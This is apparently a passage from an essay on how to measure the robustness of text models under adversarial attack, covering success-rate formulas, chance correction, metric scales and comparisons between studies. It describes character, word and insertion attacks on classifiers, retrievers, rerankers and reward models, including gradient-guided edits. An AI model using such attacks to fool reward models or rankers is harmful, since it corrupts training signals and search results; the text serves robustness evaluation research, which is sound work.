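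The ASRs in the study don't require answers on clean text. The paper repeats AdvGLUE's printed formula, which uses those answers, but ChatGPT's 39.9% for sentiment is 59 errors out of 148 attacked sentences, and its other five figures also fit plain error rates over the whole set. For an independent guesser, the error rate on attacked text and the share of correct clean answers that the attack turns wrong are both 1 − c, so the random row is correct under either definition. The two values can be very different for real systems.

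GPT-J and BLOOM may be examples of how large the difference can be. They come from different developers but have identical figures on all six adversarial tasks, including 73.6% on MNLI. Most likely, either each model gave a single label throughout a task or the table contains a copying error. If they gave a single label, no alteration changed any of their answers, so their true ASR was zero and the 73.6% was the share of texts for which that label was wrong.

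The paper also says that some models "do not beat random guessing". On RTE, six of the ten had error rates above 50%, but the set has only 81 pairs. Four of those six made 46 errors each, and a guesser would make at least that many about 13% of the time. By contrast, DeBERTa made 99 errors on the 148 sentiment sentences, and a guesser would do that badly less than once in 10,000 tests.

### Giving the same answer 24 times

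*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* uses a random baseline that also depends on the number of tries. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues asked nine models each question in 24 ways, combining two phrasings, two numbers of solved examples, two temperatures (settings that control randomness) and three levels of typographical noise. They call a model robust on a question if all 24 answers are the same, whether right or wrong. The robustness score is the share of questions on which the model is robust.

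The random baseline assumes that each answer has an independent chance of being right, equal to the model's accuracy. For an accuracy p, the chance that all 24 answers are right is p^24, which is 48% when p is 97% and less than 1% when p is 80%. On film reviews, the models had accuracies of 95% to 97%, which fits the reported baselines of 33% to 54%. The models' robustness on these reviews was 81% to 94%.

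This baseline is easier to beat than it looks because it assumes that a model's errors fall on random questions each time. If a model always fails on the same 3% of questions and always succeeds on the others, at least 97% of its answers are consistent. Some questions are harder than others for real models, so these models should score above the baseline even when they are sensitive to wording. The gap between their score and the baseline shows that errors cluster on particular questions, but it doesn't measure how many of the remaining changes in answers the rewording caused.

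Consistency has the same weakness as the retention ratio, because a model that labels every film review "positive" gets 100%. The paper's appendix includes a less artificial case from the ToRR benchmark, which defines robustness by how little a model's score varies on each question. On a set of financial questions, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest performance of 14 models, at 0.04, and the highest robustness, at 0.63. When a model nearly always fails, its score has little room to vary. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that robustness rises with performance across datasets, but this result shows that very weak models can be exceptions.

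(The appendix also prints PDR with the ratio upside down, dividing the clean score by the perturbed one. With answers scored 0 or 1, that divides by zero whenever the perturbed answer is wrong.)

### Reruns and random changes

Two controls help to separate an attack's effect from the effect of trying many times.

One baseline is the worst result from rerunning the unchanged text as many times as the attack tried altered versions. Any drop in score comes from the model's answers varying between runs. The other baseline is the worst result from random changes. The tester alters the same number of words or characters as the attack, makes the same number of tries and applies the same checks that the label still fits. Any further drop comes from the model's sensitivity to arbitrary changes.

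The table shows the result each control would give on a balanced two-label task with ten tries per text. The last row describes an imaginary classifier that a few particular synonyms mislead.

| System | Clean score | Worst of ten reruns | Worst of ten random changes | Search attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses afresh each time | 50% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Guess depends on the exact text | 50% | 50% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
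| Always gives the same label | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Misled by particular synonyms | 90% | 90% | near 90% | far below 90% |

The last row is the only one where the search finds something that repetition and random changes would miss. The second row shows why reruns aren't enough for a model with its randomness switched off.

The random baseline has to match the attack in the number of tries as well as the size of the change. In the earlier example, where one random change broke 5% of the right answers, fifty random tries per text broke about 92%. A search attack that breaks 92% in fifty tries is no more effective than random changes, but comparing it with a single random change per text would make it look about eighteen times as effective.

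The 24-way experiment contains partial versions of both controls. Changing the temperature had no statistically detectable effect on average accuracy in any of the six datasets, though individual answers can change in both directions without changing the average. The noise condition replaced spaces with other characters or added random 70-character strings before and after the prompt. The factor that appears to represent this condition in the paper's statistical tables had a detectable effect on four datasets, while paraphrasing had no detectable effect on any. None of the effects explained more than about 0.5% of the variation in scores. Still, meaningless characters seem to have changed average accuracy at least as much as paraphrasing did, so a drop after paraphrasing is weak evidence that the model has trouble with the new words unless the tester also tries random changes. The paper did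 not test adversarial attacks and warns that its conclusions may not extend to them.

With both controls, a tester can divide the loss into parts. Suppose a system scores 90% on clean text, 88% on the worst of ten reruns, 70% on the worst of ten random changes and 40% under a ten-try search attack. Of the 50 points lost, 2 come from answers that vary between reruns, 18 from sensitivity to arbitrary changes and 30 from the attack's choice of changes. A tester using only the retention ratio, 40/90, would attribute all 50 points to the attack.

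## Normalising scores other than accuracy

Dividing one score by another makes sense only if zero on the scale means none of the measured quantity. Many language metrics lack such a zero, as do the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. A fall from 20°C to 10°C halves the Celsius reading, but the same fall, from 68°F to 50°F, leaves 74% of the Fahrenheit reading. Neither percentage measures how much heat is left.

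### Two scales for one detector

Inserted symbols cut the AUROC of Eger and Benz's old toxic comment detector from 0.93 to 0.66, which is 71% of the clean value. Some researchers rescale an AUROC of A to 2A − 1, which is the probability of ranking a toxic comment above a harmless one minus the probability of ranking it below. On that scale, the detector falls from 0.86 to 0.32, or 37% of the clean value, although rescaling doesn't change how it ranks the comments.

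Chance correction gives 37% on both scales. With AUROC the floor is 0.5, and the calculation is 0.16/0.43. With 2A − 1 the floor is 0, and it is 0.32/0.86. The two agree because any linear change of scale, which turns a score s into αs + β, cancels out:

[(αa + β) − (αc + β)] / [(αs0 + β) − (αc + β)] = (a − c)/(s0 − c).

A nonlinear change of scale changes the fraction of its score that a detector retains, even after subtracting the chance baseline. For example, studies of perception often convert AUROC to d′, the gap between the average scores of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. The conversion assumes that both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width. The detector's d′ falls from 2.09 to 0.58, so it retains 28% of its original d′. On 2A − 1, where A is the AUROC, it retains 37%. Guessing scores zero on both scales, so subtracting the chance baseline can't determine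 which percentage to use.

### When lower is better

Edit distance falls as outputs improve, so Eger and colleagues used 1/g, where g is the distance. Suppose g is the number of changes divided by the length of the longer sequence, and an attack raises it from 0.2 to 0.4. Then 1/g falls from 5 to 2.5, so the model keeps 50% of its clean score. With the equally natural 1 − g, the score falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and the model keeps 75%.

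A normalised distance cannot exceed 1, so 1/g cannot fall below 1 and the ratio cannot fall below the clean distance. A system with a clean distance of 0.2 keeps at least 20% even if every symbol comes out wrong, while a better system with a clean distance of 0.02 can fall to 2%. (Eger and colleagues normalise the distance in their test of human readers. For the pronunciation task they say only that they averaged it.)

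The pronunciation system's score fell by 40% at p = 0.1, which means its distance rose by two-thirds. If the distance was normalised and started at 0.05, it rose to 0.083, and 1 − g fell by only 3.5%.

A distance, where lower is better, can be corrected for chance without first converting it to a score where higher is better. Suppose the pronunciation distance is 0.2 on clean inputs, 0.4 under attack and 0.8 for pronunciations unrelated to the words. The share of above-chance performance kept under attack is then (0.8 − 0.4)/(0.8 − 0.2), or 0.67. Converting each distance g to 1 − g gives the same answer because the change is linear, but converting it to 1/g gives 0.33. A tester can measure the chance distance by comparing each output with the correct pronunciation of a different word.

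### Accuracy and error

Relative changes in accuracy and in error rate can rank two systems in opposite orders, even though both scales have a true zero (no right answers for accuracy, no wrong answers for error rate). If one system's accuracy falls from 95% to 90% and another's from 60% to 55%, the first keeps a larger share of its accuracy, 94.7% against 91.7%. But the first system's error rate doubles, from 5% to 10%, while the second's rises by a factor of only 1.125, from 40% to 45%.

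Error rate is a linear function of accuracy, so correcting for chance removes the conflict by giving the same score on both scales. On a balanced two-label task, the first system keeps 0.89 of its above-chance performance and the second keeps 0.50. The increase in errors still matters to someone who corrects them by hand, because the first system now creates twice as much work.

*Benchmarking the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks to Common Corruptions* (2022), a study of medical images, uses this growth as its relative measure. It averages a model's error over nine kinds of image damage at five severities, then divides that average by the model's own clean error. Each new mistake therefore raises the result more when the clean error is lower.

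Forecasting errors have no upper limit, which further complicates normalisation. Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, compare each model's mean squared error under simulated sensor faults with its error on clean data. If the mean squared error quadruples, its square root only doubles, so the measured degradation depends on which measure the tester uses. Windmann et al. also report the clean error and the error under the worst fault, so readers can redo the calculation.

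A sensible floor for forecasts is the error of a naive forecaster that repeats the last observed value. Windmann and colleagues tested Chronos-2, a general-purpose forecasting model, without further training. On two of the four datasets, it did no better than this floor on clean data, so it had no skill above the floor to retain there, however much its performance degraded.

### Dividing by another model's error

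Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, divide by the error of a fixed reference model. Their test applies 15 corruptions, such as fog, blur and noise, to photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, at five severities each. The reference is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. For a model f and a corruption c, with E as the error rate and s as the severity, the corruption error is

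CE = Σₛ E(f, s, c) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, s, c).

The mean corruption error (mCE) divides a model's error on each of 15 corruptions by AlexNet's error on the same corruption, then averages the results. Dividing by AlexNet's error adjusts for differences in difficulty, since fog hides more of an object than a change in brightness does. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) gives the formula for any baseline model and treats a result above 1 as a sign that the model is less robust than the baseline.

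Hendrycks and Dietterich say that any baseline will do, even one that is always wrong. With that baseline, mCE is the plain average of error rates. But the choice of baseline can change how models rank. Suppose AlexNet has error rates of 80% on fog and 40% on brightness, model P has 60% and 30%, and model Q has 70% and 22%. Q has the lower mCE when AlexNet is the baseline (0.71 against 0.75), but P has the lower plain average (45% against 46%).

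A model can also earn a low mCE just by being accurate on clean images. The relative corruption error subtracts each model's clean error first:

Relative CE = Σₛ [E(f, s, c) − E(f, clean)] / Σₛ [E(AlexNet, s, c) − E(AlexNet, clean)].

(The printed formula omits the inner brackets. Subtracting the clean error only once would give ResNet-50 about 0.8, not the published 1.05.)

ResNet-50, a later classifier than AlexNet, had an mCE of 76.7% but a relative mCE of 105.0%. From results like these, Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness to corruption had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, and that better clean accuracy explained most of the improvement in mCE.

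That conclusion depends on the normalisation. The numerator of relative CE is the absolute drop in accuracy, and ResNet-50 had more clean accuracy to lose (76.1%, against AlexNet's 56.5%). The last two columns below rescale the published averages by the clean scores. One compares the share of clean accuracy each model lost with the share AlexNet lost. The other compares the growth in errors, the measure from the medical study. All these classifiers are now outdated.

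| Model | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE | Share of accuracy lost (AlexNet = 1) | Growth in errors (AlexNet = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% | 0.78 | 1.40 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% | 0.70 | 1.25 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% | 0.65 | 1.30 |

ResNet-50 looks slightly worse than AlexNet by accuracy points lost, clearly better by the share of accuracy lost, and clearly worse by growth in errors. Correcting for chance barely changes the share of accuracy lost, because random guessing among 1,000 classes is right only 0.1% of the time.

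A text benchmark could use an old model such as RoBERTa as its reference in the same way. This works best with stored texts, because a search attack produces different texts for each model, so the reference model's error wouldn't measure how hard the other model's texts were.

### Similarity scores for generated text

A translation has many acceptable versions, so testers score how similar it is to a human reference. Michel and colleagues also score how similar the altered source sentence is to the original, because an attack that rewrites the source can hardly blame the system for a different translation. If t0 is the similarity of the clean translation to the reference and t is that of the attacked one, the relative loss is

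d = (t0 − t)/t0,

or 0 if the translation improved. With s_src as the similarity between the original and altered source, the attack succeeds if

s_src + d > 1.

This is the same as d > 1 − s_src, so the attack has to reduce the output's similarity by a larger share than the input's.

The table gives their results for an old French-to-English system. Each attack replaced up to three words. One could substitute any word, another could substitute only words with similar embeddings, and the third could only swap letters within a word or, where that was impossible, repeat its last letter. The similarity measure is chrF, which measures the overlap in short runs of characters.

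| Attack | Source similarity | Relative loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 74.29% | 25.59% | 0.999 |
| Similar word | 77.62% | 15.22% | 0.928 |
| Letter changes | 86.62% | 23.60% | 1.102 |

The unrestricted attack was the strongest by relative loss alone, but it also damaged the source the most. Only the letter changes had an average sum above 1 for every system and language pair.

The threshold of 1 is a convention, because the two terms use different scales. The output loss is a fraction of the clean score, 57.49, while the source loss is the number of points below a perfect 100. Measured in points, the letter changes lower the output score by about 13.6 and the source score by 13.4, so they only just succeed. The unrestricted attack lowers them by about 14.7 and 25.7.

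The result also depends on how well chrF tracks meaning. Michel and colleagues found that chrF correlated with human similarity ratings at 0.586 for French and 0.497 for English, which was higher than the two other measures they tried but far from perfect. In one example, letter swaps in "C'était en Juillet 1969" changed the translation from "This was in July 1969" to "This is. in 1969". The relative loss was zero even though the month was missing, probably because the reference began with "This is", which the changed translation matched better.

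A chrF of zero means that two texts share no runs of characters, but unrelated English sentences usually share some. A tester can measure a floor by scoring each translation against the reference for a different sentence. If that floor were 20, a system whose score fell from 57.5 to 42.8 would keep 61% of its score above the floor, compared with 74% of its raw score.

### Pass rates for code

A generated program either passes its tests or fails them, so a score of zero means that no program passed. Guessing also scores close to zero if the tests are good. For example, if a function should check whether all the numbers in a list are different, a program that always returns "True" will pass unless the tests include a list with a repeated number.

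*ReCode* makes s random alterations of each prompt, for example by misspelling the description of the task or renaming the function. With one program per prompt, the Robust Pass rate, RP, is the share of problems for which the model solves all s altered versions. Robust Drop, RD, is the performance drop rate with RP as the attacked score:

RD = (Pass − RP)/Pass.

Robust Relative, RR, is the share of problems whose result changes. A problem counts as a loss if the model solves the original but fails any altered version, and as a gain if it fails the original but solves any altered version. (*A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* describes the RP in the drop formula as "the robust relative value", which is easy to confuse with RR.)

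Testers often let a model make several attempts. They sample n programs for each prompt and count the number r that are correct on all s versions, matching the first sample for one version with the first for the others, and so on. The chance that k samples drawn from the n include at least one of these is

1 − C(n − r, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. RP is the average of this over all problems. As k grows, RD stays about the same for the models that *ReCode* examined, because both pass rates rise together, but RR increases.

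A different model can score best on each of the three measures. These results come from now-outdated models tested on altered task descriptions from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

| Model | Ordinary pass rate | RP | RD | RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-16B-mono | 30.5% | 12.8% | 58.0% | 35.4% |
| CodeGen-2B-mono | 23.2% | 12.2% | 47.4% | 20.7% |
| GPT-J 6B | 12.2% | 3.7% | 70.0% | 11.0% |

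Of the nine models tested, CodeGen-16B-mono had the best RP, CodeGen-2B-mono the best RD and GPT-J the best RR. CodeGen-16B-mono led on RP by one problem, 21 to 20. GPT-J's RR is low partly because it solved only 20 of the original problems, which left few that it could fail after the changes. A model that solves nothing before or after the changes gets a perfect RR of 0, but its RD is undefined.

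RP is a worst result over many tries, so it falls as s rises. *ReCode* uses s = 5 and *CodeFort* uses s = 10, so their drops are not comparable. The number of tries also varies within *ReCode*. To count as robust to altered descriptions, a model has to solve 50 prompts, five for each of ten kinds of change, but function names have only six kinds of change. The average drop on HumanEval was 60.7% for descriptions and 41.6% for names, and some of that gap may come from the extra prompts. Changes to code syntax also had six kinds but caused the largest drop, 72.6%, so the number of prompts cannot explain why the drop was larger for syntax than for descriptions.

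### Models that rank texts

Search engines use retrievers to find passages that match a query and rerankers to order a shortlist. Chatbot developers use reward models to score possible answers so that training can favour the better ones. These models' scores have no fixed zero. Adding 10 to every score leaves the rankings unchanged, but turns an apparent doubling from 1 to 2 into a rise from 11 to 12.

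In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) say that a model fails when it scores an irrelevant or rejected text higher than a relevant or preferred one, but their criterion for a successful attack varies with the attack.

| Attack | Text that the attack alters | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Editing characters or words, against retrievers and rerankers | Irrelevant passage | It ranks first |
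| Editing characters or words, against reward models | Rejected answer | It scores above the preferred answer |
| Inserting the query | Irrelevant passage | It ranks first |
| Inserting an unrelated sentence | Relevant passage or preferred answer | Its score rises at all |

The last criterion is much easier to meet, since a tiny rise counts even if it changes no ranking. The undefended retriever failed 31.2% of the time when the attack inserted a sentence and 4.31% when it inserted the query, but because the criteria differ, these figures don't show that inserting a sentence is the greater danger. First-place results also aren't comparable between the two models, because an altered passage has to outrank 8.8 million others to fool the retriever but only about a hundred to fool the reranker.

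For inserted sentences, a model that scores texts at random would fail about half the time, and one that gives every text the same score would never fail. The second model is useless, so a low failure rate should be read alongside a measure of ranking quality, which Tamber and colleagues provide.

One study of reward models kept only prompts on which every model under test had scored the preferred answer above all three rejected ones, then sampled 100 of them. The clean score is therefore 100%, so the attack success rate, the performance drop rate and the absolute drop are equal. However, the results apply only to prompts that were easy for all the models.

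Tamber and colleagues' searches for edits could score 256 candidates at each of 512 steps, and they succeeded against undefended models 93% to 100% of the time. Success rates so close to 100% can't separate strong models from weak ones, so the paper also reports the number of steps. One attack, which uses the model's own gradients to choose replacements, succeeded against the retriever every time, but it needed an average of 16.2 steps before the combined defensive training and 24.2 after. Because a step count has a meaningful zero, this can be reported as an increase of about 50%.

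Step counts depend on the search limit because Tamber and colleagues record a failed attack as 512 steps. With the combined defence, simple character and word edits fooled the reward model 62.7% of the time, in 276 steps on average. If that average includes the failures, the successful attacks averaged about 136 steps.

### Zeros, floors and what stays arbitrary

| Metric | Defensible zero or floor | Choice that still affects the result |
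|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.5 | 2A − 1 or d′ |
| F1 | The best guesser's score on the same texts | Which label counts as positive |
| Edit distance | Distance to the answer for a different input | Whether to invert |
| Forecast error | A naive forecaster's error | Squared error or its square root |
| chrF and similar measures | Similarity to an unrelated reference | Which similarity measure |
| Pass rate for code | Zero, if the tests catch constant answers | Number of altered prompts |
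| Ranking scores | None for the scores; for failures, the rate without an attack | Success criterion and number of competing texts |

If the floor is correct, some conclusions hold under any change of scale that keeps better scores above worse ones. Chance-corrected values of 1 and 0 keep their meanings, and the order of attacks on one system stays the same because those attacks share a clean score and a floor.

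The choice of scale can change the order of two systems, even when both are scored with the same metric. If a second toxic comment detector's AUROC falls from 0.70 to 0.57, it keeps 35% of its clean score on 2A − 1, slightly less than the first detector's 37%, but 34% on d′, more than the first detector's 28%.

Comparisons between metrics are even weaker. CodeGen-16B-mono kept 42% of its pass rate and the toxic comment detector kept 37% of its above-floor AUROC, but this is no reason to call the code model more robust. Its figure is based on how many problems it solved when each had 50 altered prompts, while the detector's is based on how well it ranked comments when each was altered once.

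## Comparing attacks across tasks and studies

Normalising by the clean score and the floor adjusts for the system and the task, but not for the attack. One attack may change more of the text than another, make it unreadable even to people, or spend longer searching for changes that fool the system. A formula that uses only the clean score, the attacked score and the floor cannot correct for these differences, because none of those numbers measures them.

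### The same setting, different amounts of change

Eger and Benz ran all their attacks at the same three levels of p but warned that the attacks are not directly comparable. Truncation removes one letter from each chosen word, so in a sentence of length n the number of lost letters grows with p·n. In the intruder attack, p sets both the share of words attacked and the chance of inserting a symbol in each gap between letters. The number of insertions therefore grows with p²·n·m, where m is a limit on word length. The lookalike attack also uses p twice.

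The table gives the expected number of changes in a sentence of 20 five-letter words.

| p | Letters removed by truncation | Symbols inserted by intruders | Letters replaced by lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 20 | 25 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 51 | 64 |

Raising p from 0.2 to 0.8 multiplies the effect of truncation by four and the effect of the other two attacks by sixteen. Comparing truncation with lookalikes at p = 0.8 means comparing 16 changed letters with 64.

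These figures are slightly too high, because p is the maximum share of words the program can alter. The program visits the words in random order, alters each with probability p, and stops if it reaches that share, so at p = 0.5 it alters about 9.1 of the 20 words on average. The shortfall was larger for the phonetic attack, because many of its respellings were identical to the original word and the program discarded some others. Eger and Benz think this is why the attack did so little harm, so its small effect is weak evidence that RoBERTa copes well with phonetic spelling.

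They also plotted the retention ratio against the amount of text each attack changed, measured by edit distance. The relationship was roughly linear, and they concluded that to be effective, an attack mainly needs to change many characters. Ranking attacks at equal p therefore partly ranks them by how much text they change, so it is fairer to compare them at equal edit distance.

But attacks with the same edit distance can still lower scores by different amounts. At p = 0.2, truncation and lookalikes both change about four letters in a hundred. On inference, RoBERTa, now an old model, lost about 10% of its clean score to truncation and 41% to lookalikes. Eger and Benz attribute the difference partly to the way RoBERTa splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An unfamiliar symbol breaks a word into more tokens, and a sentence with too many tokens loses its ending.

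The meaning of p also varies between studies. Setting p to 0.5 changes half the characters in VIPER but only about a quarter in Eger and Benz's lookalike attack, which would match VIPER at p = 0.25.

### Characters, words and comments

Eger and colleagues suggested that VIPER hurt their pronunciation system most because that system takes single characters as input. Changing one character in that input is like changing a whole word in the input to a part-of-speech tagger.

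At p = 0.1, VIPER replaces 10% of the letters that the pronunciation system takes as input. A five-letter word contains at least one replaced letter with probability 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%, but most of its letters are usually unchanged, and the tagger can also use the neighbouring words. To damage the same share of units in both tasks, a tester would have to make 10% of the tagger's words completely unreadable. If each system then got every damaged unit wrong and its other answers stayed the same, both would lose a tenth of their correct answers, and character-level tasks would no longer appear weaker.

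The systems also differed in training: the pronunciation system learned from 5,000 words, while the tagger and the chunker, which groups words into phrases, learned from about 212,000 and used word representations from a pre-trained language model. Tagging and chunking make the cleanest comparison because they used the same sentences and the same kind of network. Both are word-level tasks, yet chunking degraded more. This suggests that task level doesn't fully explain the differences, although the two tasks also had different metrics.

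Part of the difference between tasks is probably real. Nearly every letter matters when a system works out a pronunciation, but a few words can decide whether a comment is toxic. Eger and colleagues added up a classifier's probabilities for six kinds of toxicity. The total fell from 3.29 to 0.11 when VIPER altered an offensive word in one comment, but barely changed when it altered only "he" in another. At p = 0.1, VIPER lowered the total for 24.1% of toxic comments, and in 55% of those it had altered a word from a list of 20 offensive ones. An attacker who targeted such words could do far more damage with the same number of changes, so the finding that toxic comment detection suffers least applies only to random changes.

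A more recent measure for comparing tasks has a different problem. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, applied 15 kinds of meaning-preserving change to six multiple-choice benchmarks. For each model, they recorded Yᵢⱼ = 1 if it answered version j of question i correctly and 0 if it did not. They then calculated the share of the variance that comes from differences between versions of the same question:

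average over i of Varⱼ(Yᵢⱼ) ÷ Var(Y).

This share was over half on MMLU and on GPQA, a very difficult science test, but lower on the other four benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models have become similarly competent on MMLU and GPQA, so sensitivity to wording is now the main difference between the models.

Guessing could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model knows the answers to a fraction K of the questions, however they are worded, and guesses afresh among four options for each version of the rest. With many versions, the variance within questions is (1 − K) × 0.25 × 0.75. If K is 60%, accuracy is 70% and the variance within questions is 36% of the total variance. If K is 20%, accuracy is 40% and the figure is 63%. Rewording removes no knowledge in either case, but the model looks more brittle on the harder test. This could easily explain part of the GPQA result.

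### What people can still read

A drop in a system's score is less surprising if people also struggle with the attacked text. Eger and colleagues asked six native or near-native English speakers to read sentences perturbed by VIPER and type out the originals. Even when VIPER had replaced 80% of the characters, the annotators recovered at least 93% on average, whichever set of lookalike characters it used. They also made copying mistakes on clean text, such as typing the wrong kind of quotation mark.

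The annotators transcribed the sentences and did none of the four tasks, so their 93% is not a human ceiling for those tasks. Eger and colleagues chose transcription because part-of-speech tagging would have required trained annotators. If the errors had fallen at random, only 70% of five-letter words would have been transcribed correctly, but a reader can often identify a noun with a letter missing. So human tagging accuracy on these sentences could be above or below 93%.

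One version of VIPER only adds a simple accent to each chosen letter, and the annotators in the experiment read the result almost as well as clean text. They made more mistakes with the other version, which uses more varied lookalikes. The systems' scores fell almost identically under both, so the retention ratios are nearly the same and don't show that the gap between systems and people is wider with the accents.

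A tester who has human scores on the attacked texts can measure this gap. Let h be the human accuracy on the same texts as the system's score s. The system's share of the human above-floor score is

(s − c)/(h − c).

Suppose two attacks each lower a two-label classifier's accuracy from 90% to 70%. Chance-corrected retention is then 0.50 for both. People score 95% on the clean texts.

| Texts | Classifier | People | Share of human above-floor score |
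|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90% | 95% | 0.89 |
| Attack that people read easily | 70% | 93% | 0.47 |
| Attack that confuses people too | 70% | 75% | 0.80 |

Under the attack that confuses people, the classifier stays fairly close to human performance. Most of the accuracy it loses is on texts that have become hard for anyone to classify.

Eger and Benz relied on earlier reading research for evidence that people are robust to such attacks, and did not test this themselves. They included full shuffling of the letters within words for completeness, although they doubted that people could read the result. It was the third most damaging attack on all three of their tasks, but some of that damage may not be specific to RoBERTa, since people might also struggle with the shuffled text.

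Sung, Gor and colleagues (2025), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, include human performance in their metric, AdvScore. They argue that an adversarial dataset should contain examples that people handle well and models do not, and that a dataset can stop meeting this standard as models improve. AdvScore accounts for differences in ability among people and models, and also identifies poor examples. They used 9,347 human responses and the predictions of ten language models to track progress from 2020 to 2024. Comparing models with people can separate texts that are difficult only for models from bad texts, which a low model score alone cannot do. The main drawback is the need to collect human answers.

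Some changes may even make a text easier. When Romanou and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase their questions, the average accuracy of the open-weight models often rose slightly. They suggest that the paraphrases may have standardised the language. If so, the simpler language could offset a loss from the changed wording and leave the retention ratio near 1.

### Constraints and search budgets

Testers constrain search attacks, for example by allowing only close synonyms or requiring the altered sentence to be grammatical. Stricter constraints leave fewer alterations to try, so they cannot raise the success rate of a search that tries every allowed alteration.

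In the earlier example, where each alteration had a 5% chance of breaking a right answer, a search through fifty alterations broke 92% of right answers. A constraint that leaves ten of the fifty lowers this to 40%, although the system and the original texts are the same. Michel and colleagues also found that replacing words did less damage when they permitted only similar ones, though the difference was smaller.

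The lower attack success rate may be more accurate, because a loose constraint can make even a perfect classifier look vulnerable. Suppose 2% of the permitted alterations change the correct label, and the classifier labels every text correctly. An attack that tries fifty independent alterations will find at least one label-changing text in 64% of cases, and each will be recorded as a success because the classifier's answer no longer matches the stored label. All of these successes are invalid, but a check on random alterations would find only 2% of them invalid. Human checks should therefore sample the successful attacks.

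Attacks should also be compared using the same number of queries to the model. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) discusses this problem, mainly for attacks on image classifiers. Some attacks restart several times or tune their own settings, which gives them an advantage over attacks that run once. The paper's benchmark, AttackBench, sets the same query limit for every attack. It counts both the calculations that produce the model's answers and those that attacks use to choose a change, and it keeps the best result within the limit instead of the last.

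Two implementations of the same attack can perform differently. Cinà and colleagues scored 102 attacks by how close each came to the best results found by all of them combined. On small images, APGD scored 90.9% with one software library's code and 26% with another's. They say that such gaps often come from details like the number of restarts. A tester who used the weaker version would report the model as more robust. The experiment did not cover text attacks, but those also depend on shared libraries and could have the same problem.

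Studies also choose different limits on the size of the change. One remedy is to plot accuracy against the permitted size, ε, and calculate the area under the curve up to some maximum E. Cinà and colleagues warn that this area depends on the model's clean accuracy. If r(ε) is the retention ratio at size ε, then

area = ∫₀ᴱ a(ε) dε = s0 ∫₀ᴱ r(ε) dε.

Two models that retain the same share of their clean scores at every size, but start at 90% and 60%, have areas in the ratio 3 to 2. Dividing the area by s0·E removes this effect and gives the average retention ratio. To correct for chance as well, a tester can use

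(area − cE)/[(s0 − c)E].

For text, ε could be the share of words changed or the edit distance. The average still depends on E, and it doesn't show when one model does better against small changes and another against large ones. Cinà and colleagues avoid the problem of clean accuracy by first comparing attacks on one model at a time.

### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of an underlying probability. Two rates are comparable if it makes sense to compare the underlying probabilities, which they call conceptual coherence, and if each study measures its probability validly, which they call measurement validity. They write about tests of generative AI systems, but their argument applies equally to classifiers.

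Their example of incoherence is a medical study that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Recruiting more patients would not make the comparison fair.

For a text classifier, the underlying probability might be the chance that a text the system labels correctly has a permitted alteration that makes the label wrong, and that the attack finds it within 100 queries. A study that changes the source of the texts, the rules for alterations or the number of queries estimates something else. So does a study that counts different examples. The ASR formula in the paper by Cinà and colleagues divides by all the examples, including those the model gets wrong without an attack. (It also prints the clean input where the attacked one should be, presumably by mistake.)

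Even with identical definitions, two studies can judge success differently. Suppose an attack really succeeds on a share α of texts. If a study's check recognises a share t of the real successes and wrongly counts a share u of the failures, the reported rate is

tα + u(1 − α).

Suppose the true rate α is 40%. A lenient check with t = 90% and u = 20% gives a reported rate of 48%, while a strict one with t = 70% and u = 5% gives 31%. If researchers estimate t and u from a human-labelled sample, they can recover the true rate as (reported rate − u)/(t − u), which is 40% for both checks. Correcting accuracy for guessing is the special case in which t is 1 and u is the floor.

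Measurement can also differ within one study. Romanou and colleagues scored open-weight models by the probabilities they assigned to the answer options, but scored GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both since superseded, by the letter each wrote. A written answer can be unreadable, a problem that doesn't arise when scoring by probabilities. When the prompt contained no solved examples, typos and other word-level changes lowered GPT-5's score by 5.5 points and the open-weight models' scores by between 1.6 and 4.3 points. Some of that difference could come from the scoring method or from running GPT-5 with minimal reasoning.

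A reader can correct some mismatches between studies using published figures, but others require new work.

| Difference between two studies | What a correction requires |
|---|---|
| One counts all examples, the other only those first answered correctly | Separate counts of the right and wrong answers that changed |
| The attacks change different amounts of text | Scores at several strengths, with edit distances |
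| The searches have different query limits | The number of queries each successful attack needed |
| The checks on meaning differ | Human labels for a sample of successful attacks |
| The attack code differs | A new run with the same code |

### Stable scores and stable rankings

Model rankings might survive a change of wording even when the scores do not. Two studies appear to disagree about this.

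Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 34 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. They used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each question. They then built 1,000 mixed versions of each benchmark, choosing the original or one of its paraphrases at random for every question. They ranked the models by median accuracy on these versions and compared this ranking with the one from the original questions.

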